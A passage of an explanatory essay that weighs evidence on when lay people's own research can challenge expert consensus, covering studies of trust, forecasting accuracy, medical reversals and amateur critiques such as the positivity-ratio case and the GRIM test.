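Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 reject the consensus on the vaccine because of something they heard from a friend. Sixty of them spend an evening reading about it, as do 180 of the other 900. All the readers come away feeling well informed, but none of them change their minds. A survey would then find that 25% of the people who felt well informed rejected the consensus, compared with about 5% of everyone else, only because people who already rejected the consensus were more likely to read about the vaccine.

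Confidence could also cause opposition, because someone who generally thinks highly of their own judgement will see less reason to defer. To test the effect of reading, researchers would have to randomly assign who reads, ask everyone for a verdict before and after, and follow them long enough to see whether any new confidence led them to reject the specialists. Fisher's and Scharrer's teams ran experiments but measured confidence straight after a short task.

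### Choosing between groups of scientists

When scientists disagree in public, a non-expert has to choose between them or suspend judgement. In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, the risk researcher Branden Johnson (2022) studied which signs Americans use. He began with 35 people in three focus groups. Participants said they would look for a financial stake in the outcome, a history of being right, caution in drawing conclusions, and the share of studies on each side. A larger group then rated 22 signs for reliability, how often they could find them, and how well an average American could use them. The scientists' experience, the quality of their research and their credentials received the highest ratings.

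People don't always use the signs they say they would use, so it is better to see what changes their choices. Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann (2024), in *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree*, gave 3,150 Americans real disputes about dark matter, sea level rise, and the benefits and risks of marijuana. They tested seven pieces of information about the two sides but told each person about only three:

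- whether other researchers had replicated the findings
- the quality of the information
- which side had the majority of scientists
- where the scientists had earned their degrees
- how much experience they had
- which groups supported them
- who employed them

Majority opinion, replication, information quality and experience influenced people most. The source of the scientists' degrees and their employer had less influence than these four, despite the focus groups' interest in money. *Experiments in Lay Cues to the Relative Validity of Positions* (Johnson, 2019) had reported similar experiments in which the source of the degrees was among the strongest influences. Together, these results suggest that credentials matter to people, but perhaps less when they also know how the evidence has held up.

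In these experiments, "credentials" meant where the scientists on each side got their degrees. Everyone in the disputes was a scientist, so the experiments didn't test cases where only one side has doctorates, such as a dispute between immunologists and a blogger. A doctorate is much more informative in those cases. Among qualified scientists, it seems sensible to care more about whether a result has held up than about where its discoverers studied.

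Participants learned which side was larger but not how independently its members had formed their views, so they could not have told a majority made up largely of one professor's former students from any other. Replication is better evidence in this respect because a second team could have reached a different answer, though it may repeat the first team's mistakes if it uses the same method.

The number of scientists on each side of a dispute may also influence people's judgement of the dispute more than their attitude to its subject. For example, a reader can accept that most scientists favour eating less salt and still dislike the idea. *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes* reports an experiment in which 2,600 Americans read a made-up news article about a dispute. The article gave one of 13 splits among the scientists, from all on one side to all on the other. The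 split affected how much agreement readers thought there was, but had less effect on their other responses.

In the 2024 experiments, people's interest in the subject and their knowledge of science hardly affected which scientists they believed. The information influenced choices about dark matter most, where few people have an opinion to defend, and choices about marijuana least. People who generally mistrusted scientists also responded somewhat less to the strongest signs, as one would expect, because learning that most scientists agree doesn't help if you think the whole profession is dishonest.

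These experiments show which information people use when a researcher gives it to them. Outside an experiment, the commenter would have to find out for herself that other teams had replicated a vaccine study, and the page she is reading may not mention it.

### Supporters of "do your own research"

Sedona Chinn, who has studied the slogan since before the pandemic, surveyed Americans about it with Ariel Hasell. They report the results in *Support for “doing your own research” is associated with COVID-19 misperceptions*. The polling company YouGov provided 1,500 responses from December 2020, and about two thirds of these people answered again in March 2021. Chinn and Hasell measured support by asking how far people agreed with three statements:

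- "Anyone can be an expert on something if they do enough research."
- The respondent would sooner look into things personally than depend on experts and intellectuals.
- Someone who has researched a subject personally has opinions on it as valid as an expert's.

On a scale where 4 is neutral, the average answer was 4.16 in December and 3.99 in March, so Americans were about evenly divided.

Chinn and Hasell found that, among people of similar age, education, party and news habits, each extra point of support for the statements went with 0.24 points less trust in scientific institutions on a seven-point scale. Someone who agreed would therefore be about one point less trusting than someone who disagreed. Support also went with less accurate beliefs about COVID-19, even among people who trusted scientific institutions equally. The figures for trust and beliefs were the same in March as in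 December.

Some of the link with trust exists because the survey questions overlap. A person who says she prefers her own research to relying on experts has more or less said that she doesn't fully trust them, so we would expect her to give scientists a lower trust score. The survey statements also leave out people who read a great deal and then believe their doctor.

The measure of accurate beliefs also has a weakness. Most of its nine items are sound enough, such as whether huge doses of vitamin C can prevent or cure COVID-19. But respondents lost marks for thinking that the virus came from a laboratory, even though scientists and intelligence agencies have continued to argue about its origin. Respondents also lost marks for saying that hospitals and doctors were profiting from the disease, which depends partly on what "profit" means.

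Chinn and Hasell surveyed the same people twice, so they could also look for changes. Barncard reports that supporters of the slogan became more distrustful and more misinformed between December and March, even as news arrived of successful vaccine trials. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows that support came before the change, but it doesn't show that research caused the change. Supporters may have been listening to different friends or politicians, and Chinn told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper at the University of Wisconsin, that she and Hasell weren't sure whether the supporters' own research was responsible.

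The difference was also small. According to the newspaper, support for the slogan explained about 1% of the variation in trust and misperceptions. With a link that weak, roughly 53 in every 100 people with above-average support would end up with below-average trust, compared with 47 in 100 of the rest. Chinn notes that small changes could add up over a long pandemic. They could equally fade, and we can't determine which from two surveys three months apart.

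Chinn told Barncard that support for the slogan was "really not associated with much information seeking" and was starting to look more like hostility to the establishment. If so, we can learn rather little from a survey of its supporters about people who spend time reading studies. The phrase is also useful to people who want to sell something or avoid blame. Chinn, Hasell and Shao (2026), in *What does it mean to “do your own research?”*, examined Facebook and Instagram posts about reproductive health, food and vaccines. They found it used in connection with everything from conspiracy theories to treatments that experts recommend, and looked at how people used it to raise alarm, encourage personal choice and disclaim responsibility.

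*Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026) tests whether a general wish to see for oneself attracts people to conspiracy theories. If it did, believers should prefer first-hand evidence to other people's word even when nothing political is at stake. In a perceptual task, conspiracist thinking was only weakly linked to a preference for first-hand evidence. Similarly, in earlier advice-taking tasks in Britain and Pakistan, people inclined to believe in conspiracies used other people's answers about as much as anyone else did, though they were more likely to say that they relied on others less.

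A visual task is very different from a dispute about vaccines, and someone might trust a stranger's eyesight but not a government's health advice. That choice of whom to trust is probably what matters, since people who reject official accounts seem to depend on others as much as everyone else does and to differ mainly in whom they choose.

### How much people trust scientists

Most people trust scientists. Cologna et al. (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found no country where trust was low on average. The average across all countries was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People were more confident in scientists' ability than in their character. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

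Many people doubt scientists' honesty more than their ability. That doubt gives them a reason to suspend judgement, but not to prefer their own reading of the studies over the scientists'.

The Pew Research Center (2024), in *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, found that 76% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, up from 73% in 2023 but down from 87% in April 2020, early in the pandemic. A question about scientists in general can miss distrust on a particular subject, because someone who trusts astronomers may still distrust people who test vaccines.

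Cologna et al. warn that a distrustful minority can matter a good deal, especially if it gets heavy news coverage or includes people in power. They cite research in which a minority of 10% was enough to sway the majority, and other research that put the threshold at 25%. Applying either number directly to vaccines would be rash, because people's doctors and families also influence them.

### Distrust and unanswered questions

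Two people might each spend three hours reading about a vaccine for different reasons. One believes the health agency lies, so nothing on its website could settle the matter for him. The other asked her doctor about a rumour, got a hurried "don't worry about it", and couldn't get another appointment for a month. She would have welcomed a proper answer and is still looking for one.

Chinn has described both kinds of people. She told The Badger Herald that the language she and Hasell kept encountering often treated personal experience and intuition as equal to expert advice, without necessarily portraying experts as bad or evil. She also thinks sensational reporting wears people out until they look for more accurate information or a source they trust more. During the pandemic, many people were afraid and stuck at home with internet access.

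The woman who couldn't get an appointment would probably disagree that she prefers her own research to relying on experts, since she tried the expert first. Chinn and Hasell's survey would count her among the slogan's opponents, though she had done more research than many of its supporters, so their findings about mistrust don't apply to her. Researchers could better separate people like her from the slogan's supporters by asking whether they would still have done the research if a specialist had answered their question that day. They could also ask what people did after finding a clear answer from a health agency.

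People's choice of sources may depend on how they think as well as on their motives. Vital, Trémolière and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for Truth*, gave 82 people a fact-finding task about COVID-19, and those who thought more analytically tended to prefer official sources. The sample was small and the task covered only one subject, but some people may avoid official pages because they haven't thought about who wrote the page they chose, rather than out of distrust.

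A clear explanation from a specialist may be enough for people who want an answer, but it needs some care. Nicole Krause, who studies science communication, told The Badger Herald about corrections of the false belief that mRNA vaccines contain live virus. The corrections worked, but the wording from American and international health authorities led some participants to think that vaccines that do contain live virus are risky.

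A better explanation from the same agency is unlikely to help someone who thinks the agency lies. Cologna et al. suggest involving trusted people outside scientific institutions. A family doctor or a minister might persuade him where an official could not, but he would then be relying on that person's judgement of the specialists. If that person believed a rumour, they could persuade him of it just as easily.

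## Track records of experts, credentials and consensus

A family doctor who tells a patient to believe the vaccine specialists is giving good advice only if the specialists are usually right. Three questions about experts' track records are easy to confuse: whether experts judge questions in their field better than non-experts do, whether experts with better credentials are more accurate, and how often experts are wrong when nearly all of them agree. For example, someone who calls the expert consensus on a vaccine worthless because experts can't even predict elections is using evidence about individual forecasts against a claim on which nearly all specialists agree.

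### Political forecasts

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Tetlock spent 20 years collecting 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts with an average of over 12 years in their fields. Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Someone who knew nothing could have spread the points evenly.

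The experts did little better than that, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his major finding was that political experts were seriously overconfident.

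In his study of political predictions, Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts, as Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. People who cite the study often leave this out. The study is a reason to doubt experts' political predictions, but it is a stronger reason to doubt those of an untrained reader.

The experts forecast no more accurately within their own specialties than outside them. A scholar of Latin America who followed the Soviet Union through the newspapers could apparently forecast its politics about as well as a Soviet specialist. But that scholar had spent years learning how governments behave, and a non-expert can't gain that knowledge from an evening's reading.

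Thinking style did affect how well experts forecast. An essay at Cato Unbound describes two types, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes draw on many sources, are less sure of themselves, and say "however" more often than "moreover". The foxes forecast better. A novice choosing between two commentators could listen for such hedging, although a person may also hedge because they know very little.

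We can't learn much about consensus from these results. Tetlock began the project after hearing renowned experts confidently contradict one another. If three experts each expect a different outcome, at least two will be wrong, but a reader who ignores all three hasn't rejected a consensus, because the experts disagreed.

### Social trends and existential risks

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists predict social trends. In May 2020, 86 teams of them forecast up to 12 American trends month by month for a year, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The organisers, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, also recruited 802 members of the public and gave everyone the same 39 months of past data. They compared each forecaster's errors with those of a simple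 method that assumes next month will look like this one.

The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four trends, by between 0.71 and 0.93 standard deviations. On the other eight, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, though most favoured the scientists. A second analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. The scientists beat all three of the organisers' simple statistical methods on only one of the 12 trends. In a second round that November, 120 teams with six more months of data beat all three on five trends.

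The organisers gave the public unusual help by showing them the most useful evidence, the past data, in a form that anyone could extend by eye. Scientists who used the data did better than the public by about 0.39 standard deviations, but those who ignored it and relied on theory or intuition did not. The forecasts also covered the first year of a pandemic, when past trends were a poor guide for everyone.

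The public did much worse in another test. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with exceptional forecasting records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups argued for four months and neither moved the other's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the scores.

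In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

So non-experts can match specialists at forecasting, but the ones who did so here had already proved their skill and spent months on the questions. The educated public are more like the commenter. They may have done so much worse here than in Grossmann's study because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and inexperienced forecasters may overestimate the probability of such events.

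The specialists and the superforecasters made different mistakes. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress in both subjects, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. A reader who always discounted specialists' enthusiasm for their own field would therefore have improved the hydrogen forecast but made the AI forecast worse.

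Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A non-expert can look up a trend in ten minutes, so she can fairly be sceptical when an expert predicts a sharp break from it, even if she doesn't know the subject well. But she would do better to rely on the trend than on her own theory about what will happen.

### Predicting the results of studies

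Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether researchers who repeated the studies behind 27 prominent findings would get the same results. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% if they had also learned how strong the original evidence was. The 59% figure is close to the 60% that the earlier calculations assumed for an amateur.

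Participants seem to have relied on whether a finding sounded plausible. This works to some extent, because counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate, as the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* concludes. A sense that a claim about a vaccine "sounds wrong" is probably worth much less, because people have a lifetime's experience of how others behave but no comparable experience with antibodies.

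Researchers can do better when they pool their judgement. The Living Library describes a market in which researchers bet on whether 21 studies would replicate. They expected 63% to replicate, and 62% did. They also gave higher odds to the 13 studies that replicated than to the eight that didn't. Some of their advantage over Hoogeveen's participants must come from combining many opinions, since a market price doesn't show how well each trader would have done alone.

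*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) compared how accurately individual experts and non-experts predicted the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed buttons for points under 18 conditions, such as higher pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the average score in three conditions and predicted the other 15. The 208 academic experts missed the true score by about 170 points on average, or roughly 8%. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, and online workers who made forecasts did much worse, missing by about 270 points.

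When DellaVigna and Pope compared only how well people ranked the 15 conditions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The correlation between predicted and actual order was about 0.4 for a typical member of every group. Many non-experts had a fair idea of which incentives would work better but underestimated the score for all of them. If the same is true of health, a lay reader might correctly sense that one vaccine has more side effects than another and still be badly wrong about how common they are.

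*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists overestimate the effects of interventions and the share of published psychology findings that will replicate. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), 53 academics and 500 online workers predicted how groups would fare when members could punish one another, and statistical models predicted more accurately than either the academics or the workers.

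### Whether better credentials mean better accuracy

DellaVigna and Pope also compared their experts' accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and heavily cited researchers less accurate than others, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. Having written a paper on the topic of a condition didn't help either, and the data ruled out an improvement of more than about 5%.

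In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested scientists on facts rather than forecasts. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals in total, from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves briefly, rated how well everyone would do on test questions, and then estimated five to ten quantities relevant to their work, such as results not yet published. They discussed their answers and estimated again.

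Correlations between the ratings and experience ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. People also agreed about who was good, even in workshops where most were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But none of the 12 correlations between these ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance.

This is right, though their figures don't show that status is useless. Each workshop had at most 25 people, so only a strong correlation would have stood out from chance. Pooling the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.19 between higher status and better estimates, both before and after discussion. This falls just short of statistical significance, but if the correlation is real, the more highly rated of two experts would give the better estimates about 56% of the time.

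Other studies have also found that expertise has little effect on forecast accuracy. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, expertise in the particular field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

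Expertise may help more on harder tasks. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 social scientists to predict which features of academic papers would be associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. Professors and people who had published on inequality did no better than the rest on the easier predictions, but had some advantage on the harder ones. The study's 25 AI models did at least as well as the humans on most tasks.

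These findings are evidence against the top of Anderson's ladder of expertise, which gives steeply more weight to scientists whose colleagues cite and honour them, but not against its lower rungs. Almost everyone in these comparisons had relevant training, so the studies can't show how much that training helps. The tasks were also narrow. A leading immunologist may be no better than a junior colleague at guessing an unpublished number, but much better at explaining why an old study misled people.

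Testing people identifies good judges more reliably than their CVs do. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, accuracy on one condition predicted accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. They used this and a few other signs, such as confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the students, and that group beat the academic experts. The average of all 208 experts' forecasts was better than 96% of the individual forecasts, and averaging five removed most of the avoidable error. In Burgman's workshops, the group's average after discussion was usually at least as good as the estimates of its most respected member. A commenter who can find out what many specialists think should therefore prefer that to the opinion of the most famous one.

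### Medical practices that failed

A poor record among individual experts doesn't show how often a whole profession is wrong. On that question, people often cite *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues. They reviewed the 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

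One of the reversed practices was vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra to relieve pain. Many patients felt better afterwards, so it seemed to work. In two trials published in 2009, patients who had a sham procedure improved about as much as those who received the cement.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search to more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, about 13% of the trials. This figure isn't comparable with Prasad's 40% because many of the trials tested new treatments.

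Neither number measures the share of all medical practices that are wrong, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. A large trial is expensive, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let doctors withhold a treatment that everyone has good reason to think works. Researchers therefore mostly test practices that somebody already doubts. Leading journals may also prefer a trial that overturns a common treatment to one that confirms it.

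Testing mostly doubtful practices can make medical practices seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. There are doubts about 100 of them, and 40 of those don't work. Of the other 900, 18 don't work. If researchers test 90 of the doubtful practices and 10 of the rest, they should expect about 36% of those they test not to work, compared with 5.8% of all 1,000.

Common practice can differ from expert consensus. Doctors may use a treatment because patients ask for it or because nothing better is available, even when many specialists doubt that it helps. But some reversals contradicted what most specialists believed, so Prasad's count of reversals is a fair reason for caution about treatments that nobody has tested in a proper trial.

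A non-expert who had rejected all 363 medical practices covered in "A Decade of Reversal" before they were tested would have been right about 146 and wrong about at least 138. To do better, she would have had to know which ones to doubt. She could, for example, check whether a treatment has ever been through a randomised trial. If it hasn't, she can fairly be less confident that it works, though some treatments have such dramatic effects that nobody needed a trial.

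### Claims that should last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that we can identify scientific claims that later research will not overturn, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun or that smoking causes cancer. His test relies mainly on the scientific community, which must be large, international and diverse. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact, without hedging.

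The diversity requirement serves much the same purpose as independence. Scientists from many countries and backgrounds are less likely to share a teacher, a funder or a blind spot. If nearly all of them accept a claim, the evidence has probably survived many different attempts to find fault with it.

The 95% is a share of scientists, not the probability that the claim is true. Vickers thinks the probability is much higher, because he knows of no claim that met the full test and was later overturned. If he is right, the earlier calculations used too low a value of c (0.95) for claims of this kind, and an amateur who rejects one has even less chance of being right.

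Opposition to continental drift, an obvious case to raise against him, never came close to 95% of the international community of geologists. Most American geologists rejected the idea for decades, until the evidence for moving plates persuaded them in the 1960s, but geologists elsewhere, particularly in South Africa, took it seriously much earlier.

This defence is reasonable but easy to overuse, because whenever a consensus fails, someone can say afterwards that it was never strong or diverse enough. Even if 100 independent claims had passed the test and none had later failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Historians also have to estimate how much scientists agreed before the late twentieth century, because hardly anyone surveyed them carefully until then.

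Vickers and colleagues have tried to solve this problem for future cases by measuring agreement while a question is still live. In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists a survey that takes about ten seconds to answer. It asked how far they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) responded, which is a good rate for a survey of this kind, but scientists who disagreed might have been more or less likely to reply. If researchers repeat such surveys for many claims, people will eventually be able to check, without relying on hindsight, how often a 95% consensus turns out to be wrong.

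For now, the commenter will rarely find a survey that applies Vickers's test to her question. She can instead look for evidence that comes close, such as health agencies in many countries stating without qualification that the vaccine doesn't cause the disorder.

### Why the error rates differ

Experts' failure rates differ so much between kinds of claim that an average would be meaningless.

| Kind of claim | An example about vaccines | How such claims have fared |
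|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Most adults will accept the new vaccine next year | Over a quarter of the political events that Tetlock's experts called certain didn't happen |
| Single finding | One new study links the vaccine to fewer heart attacks | 62% of the studies in the betting market replicated |
| Professional practice | Doctors should give a second dose after six months | 40% of the practices in Prasad's mostly contested sample failed |
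| Settled theory | Vaccines work by preparing the immune system | Vickers knows of no failure that met his criteria |

An expert who understands a subject perfectly can still make a wrong forecast, because the outcome also depends on events that nobody can foresee, such as a scandal or a war. Accuracy also depends on feedback. Burgman and colleagues note that weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn the next day whether they were right. A political expert may wait years to find out, and may then dispute what the outcome showed.

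A single finding can be wrong because one sample can mislead and journals prefer striking results. How often this happens varies by field. *A Prediction Model of Replication Outcomes in Social and Cognitive Psychology* (2018) reports that only 25% of the social psychology results in a large replication project were statistically significant the second time. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the second study may have missed a real effect, but a reader would have been wise to doubt most of those results.

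Repeating studies greatly reduces the share of findings that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true, and each study confirms a true idea 60% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The first round produces 120 true findings and 40 false ones, so a quarter of the findings are wrong. If other teams repeat all 160 studies independently, they confirm 72 of the true findings and two of the false ones, and the error rate falls below 3%. After another round it is about 0.2%. Settled theories have usually been through far more tests, and other sciences rely on them, so a serious mistake would cause trouble in many places. But repetition doesn't help if every study has the same fault.

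Professional practices come in between. A doctor sees patients every day, but can't see what would have happened to them without treatment. Since many people get better anyway, a useless treatment can look successful for decades.

The reliability of the claim that the vaccine doesn't cause the nerve disorder depends on how many separate studies have looked for the disorder and whether they were large enough to find it. If researchers in several countries have checked the records of millions of people, the claim is much closer to settled theory than to an untested practice. If the vaccine is new and results are available from only one trial, the claim is closer to a single finding, and there may not yet be much of a consensus to reject.

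### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi uses experts' failures to argue, much more generally, that arguments from expert opinion are weak. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion Are Weak Arguments* (2013), he says that such an argument is strong only if the expert's opinion makes the claim significantly more likely to be true. He then cites research, including Tetlock's, in which experts did only slightly better than chance and sometimes no better than novices or simple rules.

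Markus Seidel replied the following year, in *Throwing the Baby Out with the Water*, that Mizrahi undermines his own argument by relying on experts to show that experts are unreliable. Mizrahi can answer that he relies on the researchers' data and not on their word, but he didn't collect the data, so he has to trust the people who did, as Hardwig's physicists trust their colleagues.

A better objection is that the data come mostly from forecasts and difficult judgements, such as predicting an election or how a patient will respond to therapy. Researchers choose these tasks because they don't know in advance who will do well. They don't test whether chemists know the periodic table better than other people do, though a fair sample of expert opinions would include many statements of established fact. When the questions have known answers, experts often do far better, as primary care doctors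 did when Levine and Mehrotra compared them with members of the public who searched online.

Mizrahi's argument is also about the word of a single expert, but a consensus can be much more reliable than any of its members. If 25 experts each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Real experts share some of their errors, so the true gain is smaller.

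His conclusion is best supported for the kind of question his evidence covers. A commenter who reads that an economist expects a recession next year shouldn't put much trust in the forecast, however distinguished the economist is. The commenter's own guess would probably be worse, so she should use the past frequency of recessions or admit that she doesn't know.

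## Cases in which amateurs challenged or defended experts

An amateur's guess about a recession is usually worse than an economist's, but amateurs have sometimes found serious mistakes in published research and have also defended experts against other amateurs. In the best-documented cases, the amateurs spent much longer than an evening on the question, and few worked alone.

### Nick Brown and the positivity ratio

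In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the business consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if they have between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one, and otherwise languish. They said the same numbers held for individuals, couples and groups of any size. Their paper appeared in *American Psychologist*, a leading journal, and other researchers had cited it 322 times by April 2013.

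Nick Brown heard about the ratio in autumn 2011, during a part-time master's course at the University of East London. According to The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open*, he was about 50, had a Cambridge degree in computer science, and had spent most of his career running computer networks. He doubted that one exact number could apply to everybody, so he read the paper and the earlier work by Losada it relied on. On 30 November he emailed Alan Sokal, a physicist who had co-written a book about scholars who misuse scientific ideas. *Physics envy in psychology* (Sokal, 2015) reproduces parts of the email. Brown called himself "just this grad student with no qualifications or credentials", and added two pages of detailed mathematical criticism.

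Losada had borrowed three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of how a fluid moves when heated from below:

- dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
- dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
- dZ/dt = XY − bZ

In Lorenz's model, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature, while σ, b and r are fixed numbers that depend on the fluid and the heating. Losada, who had observed 60 teams of eight people, used the same equations to model business meetings. In his version, X was the balance between asking questions and arguing for a view, Y the balance between talking about others and about oneself, and Z the balance of positive and negative emotion. He set r equal to the number of strong links between a team's members.

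Anyone can retrace how this led to 2.9013. In Lorenz's model, steady flow becomes unstable once r exceeds σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1). Losada used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which give a threshold of about 24.74. He and a colleague, Emily Heaphy, converted r into a ratio of positive to negative emotions with the formula (r − 17)/b, which equals 2.9013 at the threshold. But a geophysicist picked 10 and 8/3 in 1962 because they were convenient for illustrating fluid flow, not because they described emotions. Changing b to 2 gives a ratio of about 2.2, and changing it to 3 gives about 3.2.

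Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, raised the more basic objection that equations like these apply only to quantities that change smoothly and depend on nothing outside the model. Losada never showed that the mood of a meeting behaves this way, and it seems unlikely, since someone might walk in with bad news. He also published no data on how X, Y and Z changed during a meeting. The number of links also depends on the size of the group. If he counted links as Brown and colleagues think he did, a couple can have at most two, so no couple could reach the threshold of 24.74.

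Harris Friedman, the third author, was a psychologist. The three submitted their paper in July 2012. Ten days later, the journal's managing editor rejected it without sending it to reviewers, because the journal accepted comments only within two or three months of an article's publication. They appealed to the editor-in-chief, who reversed the decision three hours later. The paper came out in 2013, less than two years after Brown's email.

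Fredrickson replied that she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to defend Losada's mathematics on her own, but that other evidence still linked higher ratios to flourishing. The journal withdrew part of the 2005 paper (Retraction Watch, *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*), and another of the three papers behind the ratio later received a formal warning (Retraction Watch, *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*). In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) answered that there was still no evidence for any tipping point. Sokal accepts that people with higher ratios tend to do better on various measures, though he says it isn't clear which causes which. Brown therefore refuted the claim of a precise tipping point, but not the vaguer claim that higher ratios are linked to flourishing.

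Brown's success was remarkable, but he did not overturn a consensus among people who had examined the mathematics. Most psychologists can't judge differential equations, and those who cited the paper presumably took them on trust. People who could judge them had already objected. Brown and colleagues quote a Finnish team that complained in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, and the mathematician Andrés Navas published a similar critique in French in 2011. Brown was an outsider in psychology, but the mistake was in mathematics, where he had some training and Sokal had a great deal.

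### A check that needs only arithmetic

Brown later worked with James Heathers, another critic of published research, on a test that almost anyone can use. They called it GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong.

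In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers tried this on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could test 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one average that looked impossible. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and obtained it for nine, all of which contained at least one reporting error.

An error of this kind doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is false. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, notes that an impossible average is probably due to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty. The test is also easy to misapply. The average of 3.47 becomes possible if one of the 20 people skipped the question, because 66/19 rounds to 3.47, or if each person's score was the average of three ratings, because 208/60 also rounds to 3.47.

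A real dispute depended on this second point. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several averages that seemed impossible, but he had assumed each participant gave one rating. The researchers replied that they had combined two or three ratings for each smell, which made some of the averages possible.

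The test also gets weaker as studies get larger. An invented average with two decimal places has an 80% chance of failing in a study of 20 people and a 50% chance in a study of 50. With 100 people or more, the test detects almost nothing, so a large vaccine trial would pass even if its averages were wrong.

Checking published papers has become organised work. In an article whose headline includes the words "Anyone can do this", Retraction Watch (2025) reports that experienced fraud-hunters have published a toolkit for checking papers. Retraction Watch's parent organisation received $900,000 to examine medical articles that affect people's health.

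### AIDS treatment activists

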